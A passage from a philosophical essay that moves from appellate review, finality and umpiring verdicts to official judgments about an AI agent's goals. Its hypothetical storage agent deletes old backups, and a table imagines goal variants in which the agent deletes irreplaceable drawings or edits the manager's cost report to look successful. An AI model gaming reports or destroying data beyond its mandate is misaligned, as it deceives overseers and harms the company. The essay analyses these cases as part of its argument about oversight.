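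A further court improves the answers only if it has better judgment or better evidence, such as a witness found after the trial. If better judgment makes the second court right 95 per cent of the time, the system's accuracy rises to 95 per cent, and the second court is right in about 77 per cent of its disagreements with the first. Without new evidence, a higher court may be at a disadvantage on questions of fact. Jackson noted that the trial court watches the witnesses and gives each case far more time, while an appeal court has a printed transcript. If that lowered the second court's accuracy to 75 per cent, about 65 per cent of its reversals would be mistakes.

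A system can also do better by combining opinions instead of letting the last one prevail. If three independent courts vote, each 85 per cent accurate, the majority is right 93.9 per cent of the time. The majority is wrong only when at least two courts make the same mistake, which is less likely than a mistake by a single court deciding alone.

Under habeas corpus, a federal judge can free a prisoner whom the state courts convicted but cannot convict a defendant whom they acquitted. Suppose 3,600 guilty people and 400 innocent people stand trial, and each court is right 85 per cent of the time, whether the defendant is guilty or innocent. The first court convicts 3,060 guilty people and 60 innocent ones. The second court reviews every conviction and frees 459 of the guilty and 51 of the innocent.

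Only one release in ten is then correct, and the share of all defendants who get the right result falls from 85 to about 75 per cent. But the number of innocent people in prison falls from 60 to 9. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse it is to imprison an innocent person than to free a guilty one. The eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. Here nine guilty people go free for each innocent one, so by Blackstone's ratio the review is just worth having, before counting its cost. Jackson's warning about reversals still holds, but a legal system may reasonably accept more mistakes overall to imprison fewer innocent people.

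### Reasons to stop

Paul Bator, a Harvard law professor, made the best-known case for ending review in *Finality in Criminal Law and Federal Habeas Corpus for State Prisoners* (1963). He argued that no procedure can guarantee that a court has found the truth. If a conviction is lawful only when it is correct, a second court must check the first, but the second may also be mistaken, and so may any court that checks it. Bator proposed that a federal judge should normally ask whether the state courts had given the prisoner a full and fair process, which the judge could decide without retrying the case. Taken strictly, his approach would leave a prisoner in custody even if she could prove her innocence after a fair trial, unless the governor pardoned her.

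In passages that the Federal Judicial Center reprints, Bator also says that deciding federal questions is part of a state judge's job, and that routine second-guessing may damage the judge's "inner sense of responsibility". Jackson similarly thought that federal judges would stop looking carefully for a deserving petition if they had to search through hundreds of worthless ones. If they are right, adding another court could make each court less careful and lower the 85 per cent in the calculation. The loss would matter most in the many cases that never go beyond the first court.

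This is plausible, but Jackson's figures do not establish it. A success rate of 1.8 per cent could mean that nearly all the petitions were worthless, or that tired judges were missing good ones. Jackson believed both were happening, but the rate alone cannot show how much each contributed.

Other arguments for ending review do not depend on accuracy. Alexander and Schauer's *On Extrajudicial Constitutional Interpretation* (1997) defends the Supreme Court's claim in *Cooper v. Aaron* (1958) that its readings of the Constitution bind every other official. People disagree about what governments ought to do, and one purpose of a constitution is to settle some of those disagreements so that people can act together. But people also disagree about what the constitution means. If each official followed his own reading, the original disagreements would return as disagreements about interpretation,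 so the system needs one interpreter whose reading binds the rest.

Officials will sometimes think this interpreter mistaken. Alexander and Schauer answer that officials already have to obey parts of the Constitution they think mistaken, and that obeying a mistaken interpretation of it is only a small step further. They do not ask anyone to pretend to agree. *Defending Judicial Supremacy* (Alexander and Schauer, 2000), their reply to critics, gives the example of a driver who keeps to 55 miles an hour while loudly condemning any limit below 70. They also quote Justice Louis Brandeis, who wrote in 1932 that in most matters it is more important for a rule of law to be settled "than that it be settled right".

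The reply addresses the slogan Hart attacked, that the Constitution is what the judges say it is. Alexander and Schauer, who cite Hart on this point, agree that the slogan makes no sense as an account of what lawyers do when they argue before the Supreme Court. But they think it is a good attitude for presidents, legislators and governors to take toward the Court's decisions.

A settlement can be terrible. In *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857), the Supreme Court held that Black Americans could not be citizens and that Congress could not keep slavery out of the western territories. As Alexander and Schauer acknowledge, Abraham Lincoln refused to treat the decision as binding on everyone. A rule that officials must always obey the Court would have required him to give way. Such a rule may still do more good than harm over the years if officials who trust their own readings usually do worse than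 the Court, but whether they do depends on their track records. In their reply, Alexander and Schauer concede that choosing between institutions requires such evidence, and regret having suggested otherwise in 1997.

*Brown v. Allen* itself shows that a final decision may settle less than it seems to. It ended the prisoners' cases, but its seven opinions left later justices arguing about what rule the Court had laid down, and for four decades lower courts had no agreed account of what the decision required of them. In 1992, according to the Federal Judicial Center, Justice Clarence Thomas described *Brown* as the case that ended absolute deference to state courts. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor replied that the Court had rejected strict res judicata in habeas cases as early as 1924.

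In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz asks more generally how subjecting one's will and judgment to someone else's could ever be justified. In his view, an authority should base its directives on reasons that already apply to the people it directs. When it does, its directive replaces their own weighing of those reasons. A person who weighs a ruling alongside the reasons behind it counts those reasons twice. Obeying an authority is normally justified if people act better on the reasons they have by following it than by deciding for themselves.

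An authority can meet that test in two ways. It may know more than the people it directs, as a doctor does about doses, or it may get them to act together. Drivers have a strong reason to keep to the same side of the road, but little reason to prefer the left to the right until somebody chooses. Once an authority has picked the left, they should drive on the left, even though the authority needed no special knowledge of roads.

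Raz's argument is about what people should do and does not require them to believe that the authority was correct. A prison governor who receives a valid order to hold a man has a reason to hold him, whatever he thinks of the evidence.

Letting people disregard clearly mistaken rulings would leave many serious errors in place, because a great mistake may not be a clear one. Raz considers this safeguard in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) and illustrates the distinction with the example of adding up thirty numbers. If exactly one of them is a fraction and the total is a whole number, the total is clearly wrong, though perhaps by very little. A total that is wrong by thousands may look normal until somebody repeats the sum. Wrongful convictions are often like the second total, since the file shows a witness, a confession and a unanimous jury, and nothing in it reveals that the witness was lying.

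### When the harm depends on the fact

Henry Friendly, a federal appeals judge, agreed in 1970 that the courts had too many petitions, but objected that the system no longer paid enough attention to whether prisoners were guilty. He said prisoners who attacked their convictions almost never claimed to be innocent. Most complained about procedure, including how the police had obtained reliable evidence. Friendly wanted the courts to bar many of these claims and concentrate on "the unusual case of the innocent man".

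That case reached the Supreme Court in *Herrera v. Collins* (1993). A Texas jury had convicted Leonel Herrera in 1982 of murdering a police officer, and he later pleaded guilty to murdering another officer on the same night. Ten years after the trial, he produced sworn statements that his brother Raúl, who had since died, was the killer. Texas allowed only 30 days to ask for a new trial based on new evidence, so Herrera turned to the federal courts. He argued that the Constitution forbids executing an innocent person, even after a fair trial.

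The Court ruled against Herrera, six to three. Chief Justice William Rehnquist, who had been Jackson's law clerk when *Brown* came before the Court, wrote that federal habeas courts exist to correct violations of the Constitution, not errors of fact, so a claim of innocence based on new evidence was not in itself a ground for release. He assumed for the sake of argument that a "truly persuasive" showing of innocence might make an execution unconstitutional if the state offered no way to raise it, but he set the threshold very high and found that Herrera fell far short. He added that prisoners with no remedy left in the courts could ask the governor for a pardon. Justice Harry Blackmun wrote in dissent that executing someone who can show that he is innocent "comes perilously close to simple murder". Texas executed Herrera less than four months after the decision.

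Herrera was probably guilty. His new statements came late, contradicted one another in places and blamed someone who had died, and the evidence at the trial had been strong. But Rehnquist's account of what federal courts are for would apply equally to a prisoner with a much better case, so we can ask how many such prisoners there are even if Herrera was guilty.

*Rate of False Conviction of Criminal Defendants Who Are Sentenced to Death* (2014), by the law professor Samuel Gross and three colleagues, estimates how often defendants sentenced to death have been wrongly convicted. Wrongful convictions are hard to count because most are never discovered. Death sentences are a partial exception, since lawyers and judges look unusually hard for mistakes while an execution is still possible. The study covered 7,482 people sentenced to death in the United States between 1973 and 2004. By the end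 of 2004 the authorities had exonerated 117 of them, or 1.6 per cent.

That percentage is too low to be an estimate of how many were innocent. Some of the prisoners had arrived on death row only recently. Over a third had had their death sentences replaced with imprisonment by a court or governor, and once they no longer faced execution, few people kept looking for errors in their cases. The researchers therefore used survival analysis, a method medical researchers use when patients leave a study at different times. For each period after sentencing, they calculated the rate of exoneration among the prisoners who still faced execution, then combined the rates. They estimated that if everyone sentenced to death had remained under threat of execution for 21 years, 4.1 per cent would have been exonerated, with a margin of error from 2.8 to 5.2 per cent. For all 7,482 prisoners, 4.1 per cent is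 about 307 people, compared with the 117 who had been exonerated.

Gross and his colleagues call this a conservative estimate of the share who were innocent, because some innocent prisoners would never manage to clear their names. But an exoneration is also an official verdict and can be wrong. For example, a court may clear a guilty man after the witnesses have died. The researchers think it is much more common for an innocent prisoner never to be cleared, which is likely, since exoneration requires both surviving evidence and someone willing to look for it. Even so, they were checking one set of verdicts against another, with no independent record of who committed the crimes.

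The estimate also bears on Bator's argument that review need never end. Bator is right that no court can offer certainty, but another look can still be worthwhile. The 117 exonerations happened because people kept looking after a jury had convicted, and often because they found evidence the jury had never heard. New evidence is one of the conditions under which a further court improves the answer. A legal system can stop when another look is unlikely to find anything new, or when the burden of looking would outweigh the errors it might correct. That point comes later when a mistake would kill an innocent person than in a dispute over a fence.

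Settlement is valuable in itself when people need a common answer to act on and having one matters more than which answer it is. Which side of the road to drive on is the clearest example, and many rules about deadlines and elections come close. Settlement has no such value when the harm depends on a fact that the verdict cannot change. If Clyde Brown's confession was false, letting his conviction stand did not make the confession true, and an innocent man suffers as much under a final sentence as under a provisional one.

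Many verdicts serve both purposes. When a jury convicts, the police, the prison and the victim's family all need to know at once whether the defendant is going to prison. But they only need the verdict to take effect, which it can do while someone still has the power to reopen it, just as an authority can approve an AI system and later withdraw its approval. A prison can release a man it has held for twenty years when a new witness comes forward, but an execution can't be undone.

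## Verdicts that create a fact and verdicts that report one

When the foreman of a jury says "guilty", he reports that the accused committed the crime and also makes the accused a convicted criminal. Even if the report is false, the conviction stands until a court quashes it. Some verdicts mainly create a fact or mainly report one. A creating verdict makes its own content true, as when a chair declares a meeting closed. When a coroner finds that a man drowned, he gives a reporting verdict, whose truth depends on a fact that the verdict does not create.

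### Findings and exercises of power

J. L. Austin (1962), in *How to Do Things with Words*, complained that philosophers had long assumed that a statement can only describe something, truly or falsely. He collected sentences that look like statements but are used to perform an act. A woman who says "I name this ship the *Queen Elizabeth*" as she smashes a bottle against it is naming the ship, not describing the naming. Such sentences are neither true nor false, but they can fail. If nobody appointed her to name the ship, she has not named it, and a man who is already married does not marry again by saying "I do". Austin calls such an act void rather than false. He credits Hart with observing that lawyers already used the word "operative" for the clauses of a deed that carry out the transaction, as distinct from the rest, which recites the circumstances.

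Austin later sorted the things people do with words into five classes, including verdictives and exercitives. A verdictive is a finding about a fact or value that is hard to be certain about. Acquitting, diagnosing, measuring and grading are examples, and a verdictive need not be official or final. An exercitive is the use of a power, as when someone appoints an official, pardons a prisoner or declares a meeting closed. It is a decision that something is to be so, whereas a verdictive is a judgment that it is so. An arbitrator gives a verdictive when she assesses the damage to a car at £2,000, and an exercitive when she awards the owner that sum.

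An umpire's call has features of both kinds of verdict. Austin counts "Out" as a verdictive, because the call can be correct or incorrect and people argue about which it was. But he also says that an umpire who gives a batsman out makes him out. The umpire has this power because of his position.

The American philosopher John Searle gave such calls a separate category in *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts* (1975). He sorted utterances partly by their "direction of fit". A statement has to fit the world, and if it doesn't, the speaker is wrong. With an order, the world has to fit the words. If a soldier stays after his officer tells him to leave, the soldier is at fault, but the order isn't false. Saying a declaration such as "You're fired" makes the world fit the words, normally because an institution has put the speaker in a position to make it.

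Searle calls the verdicts of judges and umpires "representative declarations", meaning factual claims that have the force of declarations. An umpire who calls a runner out can be wrong about whether the fielder tagged him, but if the call survives any appeal, the runner is out "for baseball purposes". Searle says institutions need such verdicts because an argument about the facts has to end before the next step, such as sending a prisoner to jail or bringing up the next batter.

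He also points out that a judge, juror or umpire can lie in giving a verdict, while a head of state cannot lie in declaring war, however dishonest his reasons. The same test distinguishes Hart's games. A scorer who enters a run he knows nobody made is lying about the match. Under scorer's discretion, where the score is whatever the scorer says it is, the same entry could be spiteful or corrupt but not a lie.

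### Perfect, imperfect and pure procedures

The political philosopher John Rawls drew a related distinction between procedures in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Perfect procedural justice has an independent standard for the right result and a method that is sure to reach it. Rawls's example is dividing a cake when equal shares are fair. If the person who cuts the cake is selfish, has a steady hand, and has to take the last piece, he will cut it equally to get as much as he can.

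A criminal trial is a case of imperfect procedural justice. The right result is to convict the accused if and only if he committed the offence, but no set of rules guarantees it. A court can follow the law carefully and still convict an innocent person.

Pure procedural justice has no independent standard for the result. If people follow a fair procedure, the result is fair, whatever it is. Rawls's example is a series of fair bets, and a fair lottery works the same way. The holder of a losing ticket cannot say that the wrong number won, though she can complain if somebody weighted the balls. Rawls adds that people must actually carry out the procedure. The organiser cannot give the prize to his cousin just because her ticket might have won.

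Even a lottery includes some reporting. The draw makes 412 the winning number, but if the announcer reads it out as 421, he has made a mistake, and anyone who looks at the balls can correct him.

Scorer's discretion resembles the lottery because there is no independent standard for the score. But it isn't pure procedural justice, because the scorer's whims do nothing to make the score fair. An ordinary game with a final scorer is closer to the criminal trial, since the scoring rule sets a standard that the scorer may fail to meet.

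Trials, lotteries and games can all end in final verdicts, so finality does not show which kind of procedure produced a verdict. The kind of procedure matters when someone defends a result by saying that the procedure was fair. Fairness is a complete defence of a lottery result but only part of a defence of a conviction, because a fair trial can still convict the wrong person.

### A perfect game and a wrong call

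In June 2010 Armando Galarraga, a pitcher for the Detroit Tigers, was one out away from a perfect game, in which a pitcher gets all 27 opposing batters out and none reaches base. The 27th batter, Jason Donald, hit the ball along the ground, and the first baseman threw it to Galarraga, who was running to cover first base. Donald would be out if Galarraga touched the base while holding the ball before Donald reached it. The umpire, Jim Joyce, called Donald safe.

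Replays showed that Donald was out. Joyce watched one after the game and admitted his error, but the call stood and Galarraga did not get his perfect game. At the time, baseball used video review only for home runs. According to KSL's *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut*, the league began reviewing home runs in 2008 and greatly expanded video review in 2014.

In *Why Jim Joyce Wasn't Wrong*, Amber Griffioen challenges the usual description of the call as a mistake, arguing that it assumes a runner is safe or out regardless of the umpire's ruling. She compares this to Socrates' question in Plato's *Euthyphro* of whether the gods love what is holy because it is holy, or whether it is holy because they love it. An umpire may call a runner safe because he is safe, or the runner may be safe because the umpire calls him safe. An essay on NHPR, New Hampshire's public radio,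 describes the same division between people who see umpires as instruments for finding facts and people who see them as a special class of player, as much a part of the game as the pitcher.

The second view is partly right. "Safe" can describe a player's official status, and Donald had that status once Joyce called him safe. He stayed on first base, and Galarraga had to get another batter out to end the game. But Joyce was admitting that he had been wrong about the play itself. He had believed that Donald reached the base before the throw, and the replay showed him that this was false. If the call alone made Donald safe or out, Joyce would have had no reason to watch the base.

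In baseball, a correct record can rest on a wrong call. The official scorer, who decides whether a batter reached base on a hit or a fielder's error, among other things, may not contradict an umpire, according to Baseball Rules Academy's *9.01 Official Scorer (General Rules)*. Under that rule, a scorer who had seen the replay would still have to record that Donald reached base. The entry would accurately report the official result, even though Joyce's call was wrong. A club or player can request a review of the scorer's own judgment within 72 hours after it becomes final, and the league may change it if it was "clearly erroneous". After that review, nobody may change it again.

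The league now also distinguishes between finding a call correct and leaving it in force. KSL reports that in 2026 teams asked for 1,294 video reviews of decisions such as safe or out. Reviewers overturned about 53 per cent of the calls, confirmed 243, and let another 367 stand because they had no clear and convincing evidence for overturning them. So about 60 per cent of the calls that were not overturned were never found to be correct. A runner whose safe call "stands" keeps his base just as securely as one whose call is confirmed, but the review gives much weaker evidence that he beat the throw.

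### When an instrument gets the last word

Umpires once had both the authority to decide and a closer view of the play than almost everyone else. Stauff (2022), in an essay on video refereeing, quotes the sociologist Harry Collins's term for the better view, "epistemological privilege". Television weakened that privilege but not the umpire's authority. In the abstract of a 2010 paper, included in Cardiff University's *Hawk Eye Debate*, Collins observes that anyone with a television can now question an umpire's decision on good grounds. He concludes that sport should use technology sparingly, to keep decisions just, and that justice is not the same as accuracy.

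A camera may show what happened even if the rules forbid the referee to use it, and the rules may make a device's result final even on questions it cannot answer reliably. Collins (2020), in *This is not a penalty!*, argues that video offside decisions in English football had this second problem. Officials chose the frame in which a player first touched the ball to pass it, then drew lines to compare the positions of attacker and defender. At 50 frames a second, the pass could have begun up to a fiftieth of a second before the chosen frame, and a player running at 10 metres a second covers 20 centimetres in that time. Collins put the possible error at about 25 centimetres. A newspaper calculation he cites put it at 13 centimetres for a decision in which the attacker was ruled offside by 2.4 centimetres. A precise line on a screen can therefore hide an uncertain measurement, though these figures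 describe the method used in 2019.

Tennis and cricket have used the same ball-tracking technology, Hawk-Eye, in different ways. As *We Were Robbed!* (Rutherford, 2025) notes, a tennis ball that touches any part of the line is in. When Hawk-Eye makes the call, its reconstruction settles the point even if the margin is a millimetre. Cricket uses the system partly to estimate whether a ball that struck the batsman's leg would have gone on to hit the stumps. If the estimate is too close, the umpire's original decision stands, so two almost identical reconstructions can leave one batsman out and another not out. This makes sense if the reconstruction is only evidence, because an estimate this close is too weak to overturn the umpire's decision, though some viewers find it unfair. Collins and his colleague Robert Evans favour cricket's approach and describe tennis's as a bad use of Hawk-Eye.

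Major League Baseball took the same approach as tennis when it introduced its automated ball-strike system (ABS) in 2026. An umpire still calls each pitch a ball or a strike, but the batter, pitcher or catcher may challenge the call, and Hawk-Eye's measurement then decides. Each team begins with two challenges and keeps any that succeed. KSL reports that players made 10,557 challenges over the 2026 season, of which 5,686 (54 per cent) overturned the call.

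Players challenge only the calls they doubt, so their 54 per cent success rate is not the umpires' error rate. Three weeks into the season, CBS Sports' *How the ABS experiment has worked so far in the majors* found that players had challenged about 2.6 per cent of ball-strike calls, also with a 54 per cent success rate, which means that challenges had reversed about 1.4 per cent of all such calls. Nobody had officially tested the unchallenged calls, some of which were surely wrong too. The success rate also depends on who challenges and when. Over the whole season, catchers won 59 per cent of their challenges and batters 49 per cent. Players won 61 per cent in the first three innings but 40 per cent in the ninth, when they had little reason to save a challenge.

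The system locates the ball more precisely than a person can, but not exactly. According to Wikipedia's *Automated Ball-Strike System*, league officials told *The Athletic* they were 95 per cent confident that a reading was within 0.39 inches of the ball's true position. Suppose the system places a pitch 0.1 inches outside the strike zone. There is about a 31 per cent chance that the ball was in the zone, assuming that errors across that edge follow a bell curve, with 95 per cent of them smaller than 0.39 inches, and that pitches are as common just inside the edge as just outside it. The league allows for this uncertainty with a buffer around the zone when it evaluates umpires internally, but it uses no buffer for challenges. By TSN's count, a dozen challenges in the first four days concerned pitches within the stated margin of error, where the rules make the measurement final even though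 it may be wrong.

The measurement can be wrong even though the league has redefined a strike, because the league can't decide where a pitch went. UmpScorecards' *Automated Balls and Strikes*, from a site that rates umpires' accuracy, calls the new system "a formal redefinition of what a strike is", but this refers to the zone, a rectangle 17 inches wide whose top and bottom depend on the batter's height. The league can set those dimensions, and Michigan Public (2025) reported that officials lowered the zone during testing after players found it taller than they expected. If a technician discovered that a camera had slipped during a game, the league would have reason to say that some readings were wrong, which would make no sense if a strike were simply whatever the system reported.

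The 2022–23 rules of VEX Robotics, a school robotics competition, come closer to scorer's discretion. They give the head referee final authority over rulings during a match. The designers add that where a rule leaves a matter to the referee's discretion, the "right" call is the one the referee makes in the moment, and that wondering what the call "should have been" is irrelevant.

The reasons for making rulings final are mostly practical. The competition has no video replay, and most events don't have time for a long conference after each match. These are good reasons, but they don't show that no ruling was better than another. Under the same rule, referees are supposed to rely on what they saw, the official guidance and the context of the match, so a referee who decided by tossing a coin would be doing the job badly. Other rules in the manual have "black-and-white" criteria. A referee who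 misapplies one of those makes an ordinary mistake, even though the ruling is just as final.

### Three questions for any verdict

These examples suggest three questions that can separate creation from reporting in any verdict, including one about an AI system's goals:

1. Is there a standard of correctness apart from the verdict?
2. Would reversing the verdict change the fact?
3. Could later evidence show that the verdict was wrong?

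The rule about touching the base supplies the standard for the call against Galarraga. If Joyce had changed his mind, Donald would have been officially out, but his foot would still have reached the base when it did. The replay showed that the call was wrong. The last question is about what evidence could show in principle, so the call would still have been an error if nobody had filmed the play, though Joyce might never have learned of it.

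A marriage declaration, by contrast, can create the fact it states. If the law makes a couple married when the registrar pronounces them so, there is no earlier marriage for her to misreport. If a court later dissolves the marriage, they stop being married. Evidence can still upset the declaration if it shows that the groom already had a wife. In that case the ceremony was void, as Austin would say, and created no marriage. The registrar's pronouncement would have created the marriage, but it depended on whether the groom was already married, which her words could not change.

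Whether a guilty verdict reports a fact or creates one depends on what "guilty" means. If it means that the accused fired the shot, the verdict reports a fact. A reversal doesn't change who fired, and a new witness may show that the jury was wrong. If it means that he stands convicted, the verdict makes it true and a successful appeal makes it false. Jurors who think the accused probably fired the shot should still acquit him if the prosecution has not proved it beyond reasonable doubt, so later evidence that he did fire it would not show that they misjudged the case in front of them. Like a baseball call that "stands", an acquittal has full official effect without reporting that the accused is innocent.

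A diving score is harder to classify. Judges watch a diver's take-off, flight and entry, and each gives a mark from 0 to 10 in half-point steps. With seven judges, the two highest and two lowest marks don't count, and an official multiplies the sum of the other three by the dive's difficulty. If the remaining marks are 8, 8.5 and 8.5 and the difficulty is 3.2, the score is 80.

A judge who awards 9 for a belly flop has misapplied the criteria, and a recording could show that a diver's legs were apart when a judge thought they were together. But the criteria may not settle whether a good dive deserves 8 or 8.5, and then no recording could show that either mark was wrong. This is what Hart calls open texture, and the judge has to choose. The dive would stay the same if the organisers changed an 8 to an 8.5, but the diver's total and even the winner could change.

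Suppose an engineer declares that a bridge will bear a 40-tonne lorry. She is right if it will, and withdrawing the declaration would not change the bridge's strength. A collapse under a 30-tonne lorry the next morning would show that she was wrong. Years without a collapse would be little evidence that she was right if only cars had crossed. Her declaration may also create a permission by opening the road to heavy traffic, but the drivers who use it depend on her having reported the bridge's strength correctly.

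### Is every verdict partly both?

One could object that the distinction fails because every verdict both reports a fact and creates one. *What's Wrong with the Scrum Laws in Rugby Union?*, a philosophical paper on refereeing, treats truths in officiating as a mixture of judgment and action. Austin gave up the idea of a pure performative, a sentence that does something but can't be assessed against the facts. He came to think that stating a fact is an act too, like promising or warning.

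The objection is right about whole verdicts, but it does not show that their parts are inseparable. A single verdict can contain several claims, and the three questions can have different answers for each:

| Verdict | What it reports | What it creates |
|---|---|---|
| "Safe" at first base | The runner got there before the ball | His right to stay on the base |
| "Guilty" | The accused committed the crime | A conviction |
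| A diver's mark | How well the dive met the criteria | Points towards the total |
| "This bridge will bear 40 tonnes" | The strength of the bridge | Permission for heavy lorries to cross |
| "I pronounce you married" | At most, that the couple may marry | The marriage |

The entries in the last column take effect when someone with authority gives the verdict, but that authority does not make the entries in the middle column true. When one word, such as "guilty", expresses both, a person can easily take the official effect as proof that the report is true.

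A verdict can also affect the facts by changing what people do. After the engineer approves the bridge, heavy lorries may wear it out until it can no longer carry 40 tonnes. Her declaration was true when she made it, but the traffic later made it false. Conversely, a regulator declares a struggling bank sound, and the bank survives because its customers stop withdrawing their money. The regulator helped make her report true, but only because people believed her. A chair's declaration doesn't depend on belief, so if he has the power to close the meeting, it is closed even if half the members think he is joking and carry on talking.

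## What a verdict about an AI's goals is a verdict on

An official who says "this model's goals are acceptable" makes four claims: that the system tends to pursue certain outcomes, that a written standard requires certain things, that the system's goals meet the standard, and that the remaining risk is worth taking. No authority can settle what the system tends to pursue. With the right authority, though, she can settle what the standard requires, whether to take the risk, and whether the goals meet the standard in cases where the standard's wording leaves the matter open.

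### The deleted backups

Suppose a company uses an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by operating software itself, to manage its computer storage. A manager tells the agent to cut the storage bill by 20 per cent. The agent finds a folder of backup copies of the customer database and deletes every copy more than 30 days old. The bill falls by 22 per cent. A week later an engineer notices that the copies are gone and complains, so the company asks a panel of three to review the deletion.

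Under the company's two written rules, the agent may delete data that the company no longer needs, and it must not destroy anything important and irreplaceable. The panel reads the agent's log and finds that newer copies of the database survive and that nobody had opened the old ones for a year. It rules that the deletion was reasonable, and the company's procedures allow no appeal.

Under the ruling, the deletion doesn't count as a breach, and the agent keeps its permission to delete files. If the company treats the panel's rulings as precedents, the agent is also allowed to delete old backups next month. The ruling would have these effects even if the panel had misread the log.

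The ruling leaves open what the agent was trying to achieve. At least three goals could have led it to delete the same files, and they would lead to different choices later:

| The agent's goal | It finds the only copy of some old design drawings | It finds that it can edit the manager's cost report |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the bill without losing anything the company needs | Keeps the drawings, or asks | Leaves the report alone |
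| Lower the bill, whatever the company loses | Deletes the drawings | Leaves the report alone |
| Lower the figure that the manager sees | May delete the drawings | Edits the report |

The panel's findings are still some evidence about the agent. Suppose the engineer first thought it 80 per cent likely that the agent takes care to keep what the company needs. A careful agent might have a 95 per cent chance of choosing files the company can spare, and a careless agent that deletes the largest old files might have a 60 per cent chance of doing so by luck. When the engineer learns that the company could spare these files, she should raise her estimate from 80 to about 86 per cent (0.76 divided by 0.88). If the company could have spared nearly every large old file, a careless agent would have done just as well, and she would have learned almost nothing. A colleague with no authority who had checked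 the files equally carefully would have given her the same evidence as the panel.

### Four claims and three questions

Suppose the panel now goes beyond the deletion and declares the agent's goals acceptable. The three questions that separate creating verdicts from reporting ones have different answers for each of the four claims:

| Claim | Is there a standard of correctness apart from the verdict? | Would reversing the verdict change the fact? | Could later evidence show the verdict was wrong? |
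|---|---|---|---|
| The agent tends to save money without destroying what the company needs | Yes, how the agent behaves and would behave | No | Yes |
| The company's rules allow this | Not when the company is writing the rules | Yes, from then on | No, though it could show that the rules are unwise |
| The agent's goal meets the rules | Yes in plain cases, perhaps not at the edge | Only at the edge | Only in plain cases |
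| The saving is worth the remaining risk | Yes for the size of the risk, no for how much to accept | It changes whether the company takes the risk, not how big the risk is | Yes, about the size of the risk |

The company wrote the rules and can change them. If its directors announce that the agent may delete any backup more than 30 days old starting Tuesday, the rules allow it from then on. A later disaster might show that the new rule was foolish, but not that it forbade the deletion. The panel, unlike the directors, has to apply the rules as they stand, and where their meaning is plain it can get them wrong, as Hart's scorer can.

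Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, sets out the values and conduct it wants from its Claude models. When Anthropic, the businesses that build products on Claude and the people who use those products want different things from the model on safety, Anthropic's "legitimate decision-making processes get the final say". The clause also covers the verdicts those processes would reach if someone asked them. Rozenshtein (2026), in *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind*, accepts that a document with such a hierarchy is a constitution of sorts. Anthropic has given itself the last word without claiming to be infallible, since it expects parts of its current thinking to "later look misguided and perhaps even deeply wrong". The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about online content, objects in *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight* that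 the document has little on how anyone could hold Anthropic to account.

Even the writer of a standard can be wrong about what it requires if the standard refers to something the writer doesn't control. If the company's directors told the agent to delete only what a competent archivist would delete, they could still misjudge what that archivist would do. The same can be true of a standard that uses ethical words. Anthropic generally uses these words in their ordinary sense, and hopes that if there is a true ethics that binds everyone, Claude will be good by that ethics. If there is one, Anthropic could make the final decision on whether an action was ethical and still be wrong.

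Whether the deletion meets the company's rules depends partly on facts about the files. If the folder held the only copy of the database, the agent destroyed something important and irreplaceable, and a panel that ruled otherwise would be wrong. But people could reasonably disagree about whether a company still "needs" backups that nobody has opened for a year but a lawyer might ask for next year. The rule is open-textured here, so the panel settles the question by choosing an answer, unless Dworkin is right that there is usually one to find.

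To rule on the agent's goal, the panel also has to know what the goal is. It can say that lowering the bill without losing anything the company needs would be an acceptable goal, because that is a claim about the rules. But it cannot say that the agent's goal is acceptable unless the agent has this goal. If the agent is instead trying to lower the figure its manager sees, the panel has approved a goal the agent does not have.

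The decision about risk also depends on facts that the decision-maker can't change. Suppose the agent saves the company £4,000 a month by making 500 deletions, and each deletion has one chance in 10,000 of destroying something worth £50,000. The expected loss is £2,500 a month, which a director might reasonably accept. If the true chance is one in 1,000, the expected loss is £25,000 a month. The director can decide how much risk the company will take for a given saving, and she may give a rare disaster more weight than these averages do. But she can't decide what the true chance is, which depends largely on what the agent is trying to do. Similarly, Anthropic can choose to make what it calls a "calculated bet" by building a technology it thinks may be among the most dangerous in history, but it doesn't change the odds by choosing to bet.

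What the agent tends to pursue depends on how it responds to situations, which depends on its weights, its instructions, and the files and tools available to it. Neither the panel's ruling nor a reversal of it changes any of these. If the agent would have deleted the only copy of the drawings a minute before the ruling, it would still delete it a minute afterwards. The agent's treatment of the drawings could show that the panel was mistaken. The panel is therefore making a factual claim about the agent, and its authority cannot make that claim true.

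A developer could use the ruling to change the agent, for example by training it on conduct panels approved. But the change would come from the training, and might not be the one the panel wanted. As with the customer-service model trained on ratings, rewarding the approved deletion might strengthen any of the three goals in the table. Anthropic, which uses its constitution to train Claude, says the text directly shapes Claude's behaviour but warns that the behaviour might not always match the constitution's ideals. An article in Lawfare makes the related criticism that the constitution encourages readers to think of Claude as having an inner ethical orientation, while Anthropic's own research describes the strategies that models learn as inscrutable to their developers.

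### If there is no hidden goal to find

The argument so far assumes that there is a fact about what the agent pursues. One tradition in the philosophy of mind casts doubt on this, at least if the fact is supposed to be hidden inside the agent. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, traces this tradition through W. V. Quine, Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett. In 1973 Davidson described "radical interpretation", in which an interpreter knows only how someone behaves and must work out what that person believes, wants and means. To take Dennett's "intentional stance" is to explain and predict a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. On a strong version of this view, called interpretivism, to have a goal is just to behave in a way that such an interpretation fits.

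The panel could use interpretivism to defend its authority. Three goals fit the deletion of the backups. If nothing inside the agent makes one of them its real goal, a panel that picks the responsible one has made no mistake. An engineer who picks another has made no mistake either, but the company needs a single answer and has given the panel the job of choosing one. The panel would then create the fact about the agent's goal, much as the scorer creates the score in Hart's game of scorer's discretion.

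The strongest objection to the claim that no authority can settle an AI system's goals is that people often ascribe goals without supposing there is anything to discover. Chalmers gives the example of a thermostat, which plausibly has the goal of bringing a room to 70 degrees. Nobody expects to find a desire inside it. Chalmers proposes a broad category of "generalized propositional attitudes", which includes states that work like beliefs and desires in explaining what a system does, whether or not the system has a mind. He also thinks arguments over which states are really beliefs are partly about words.

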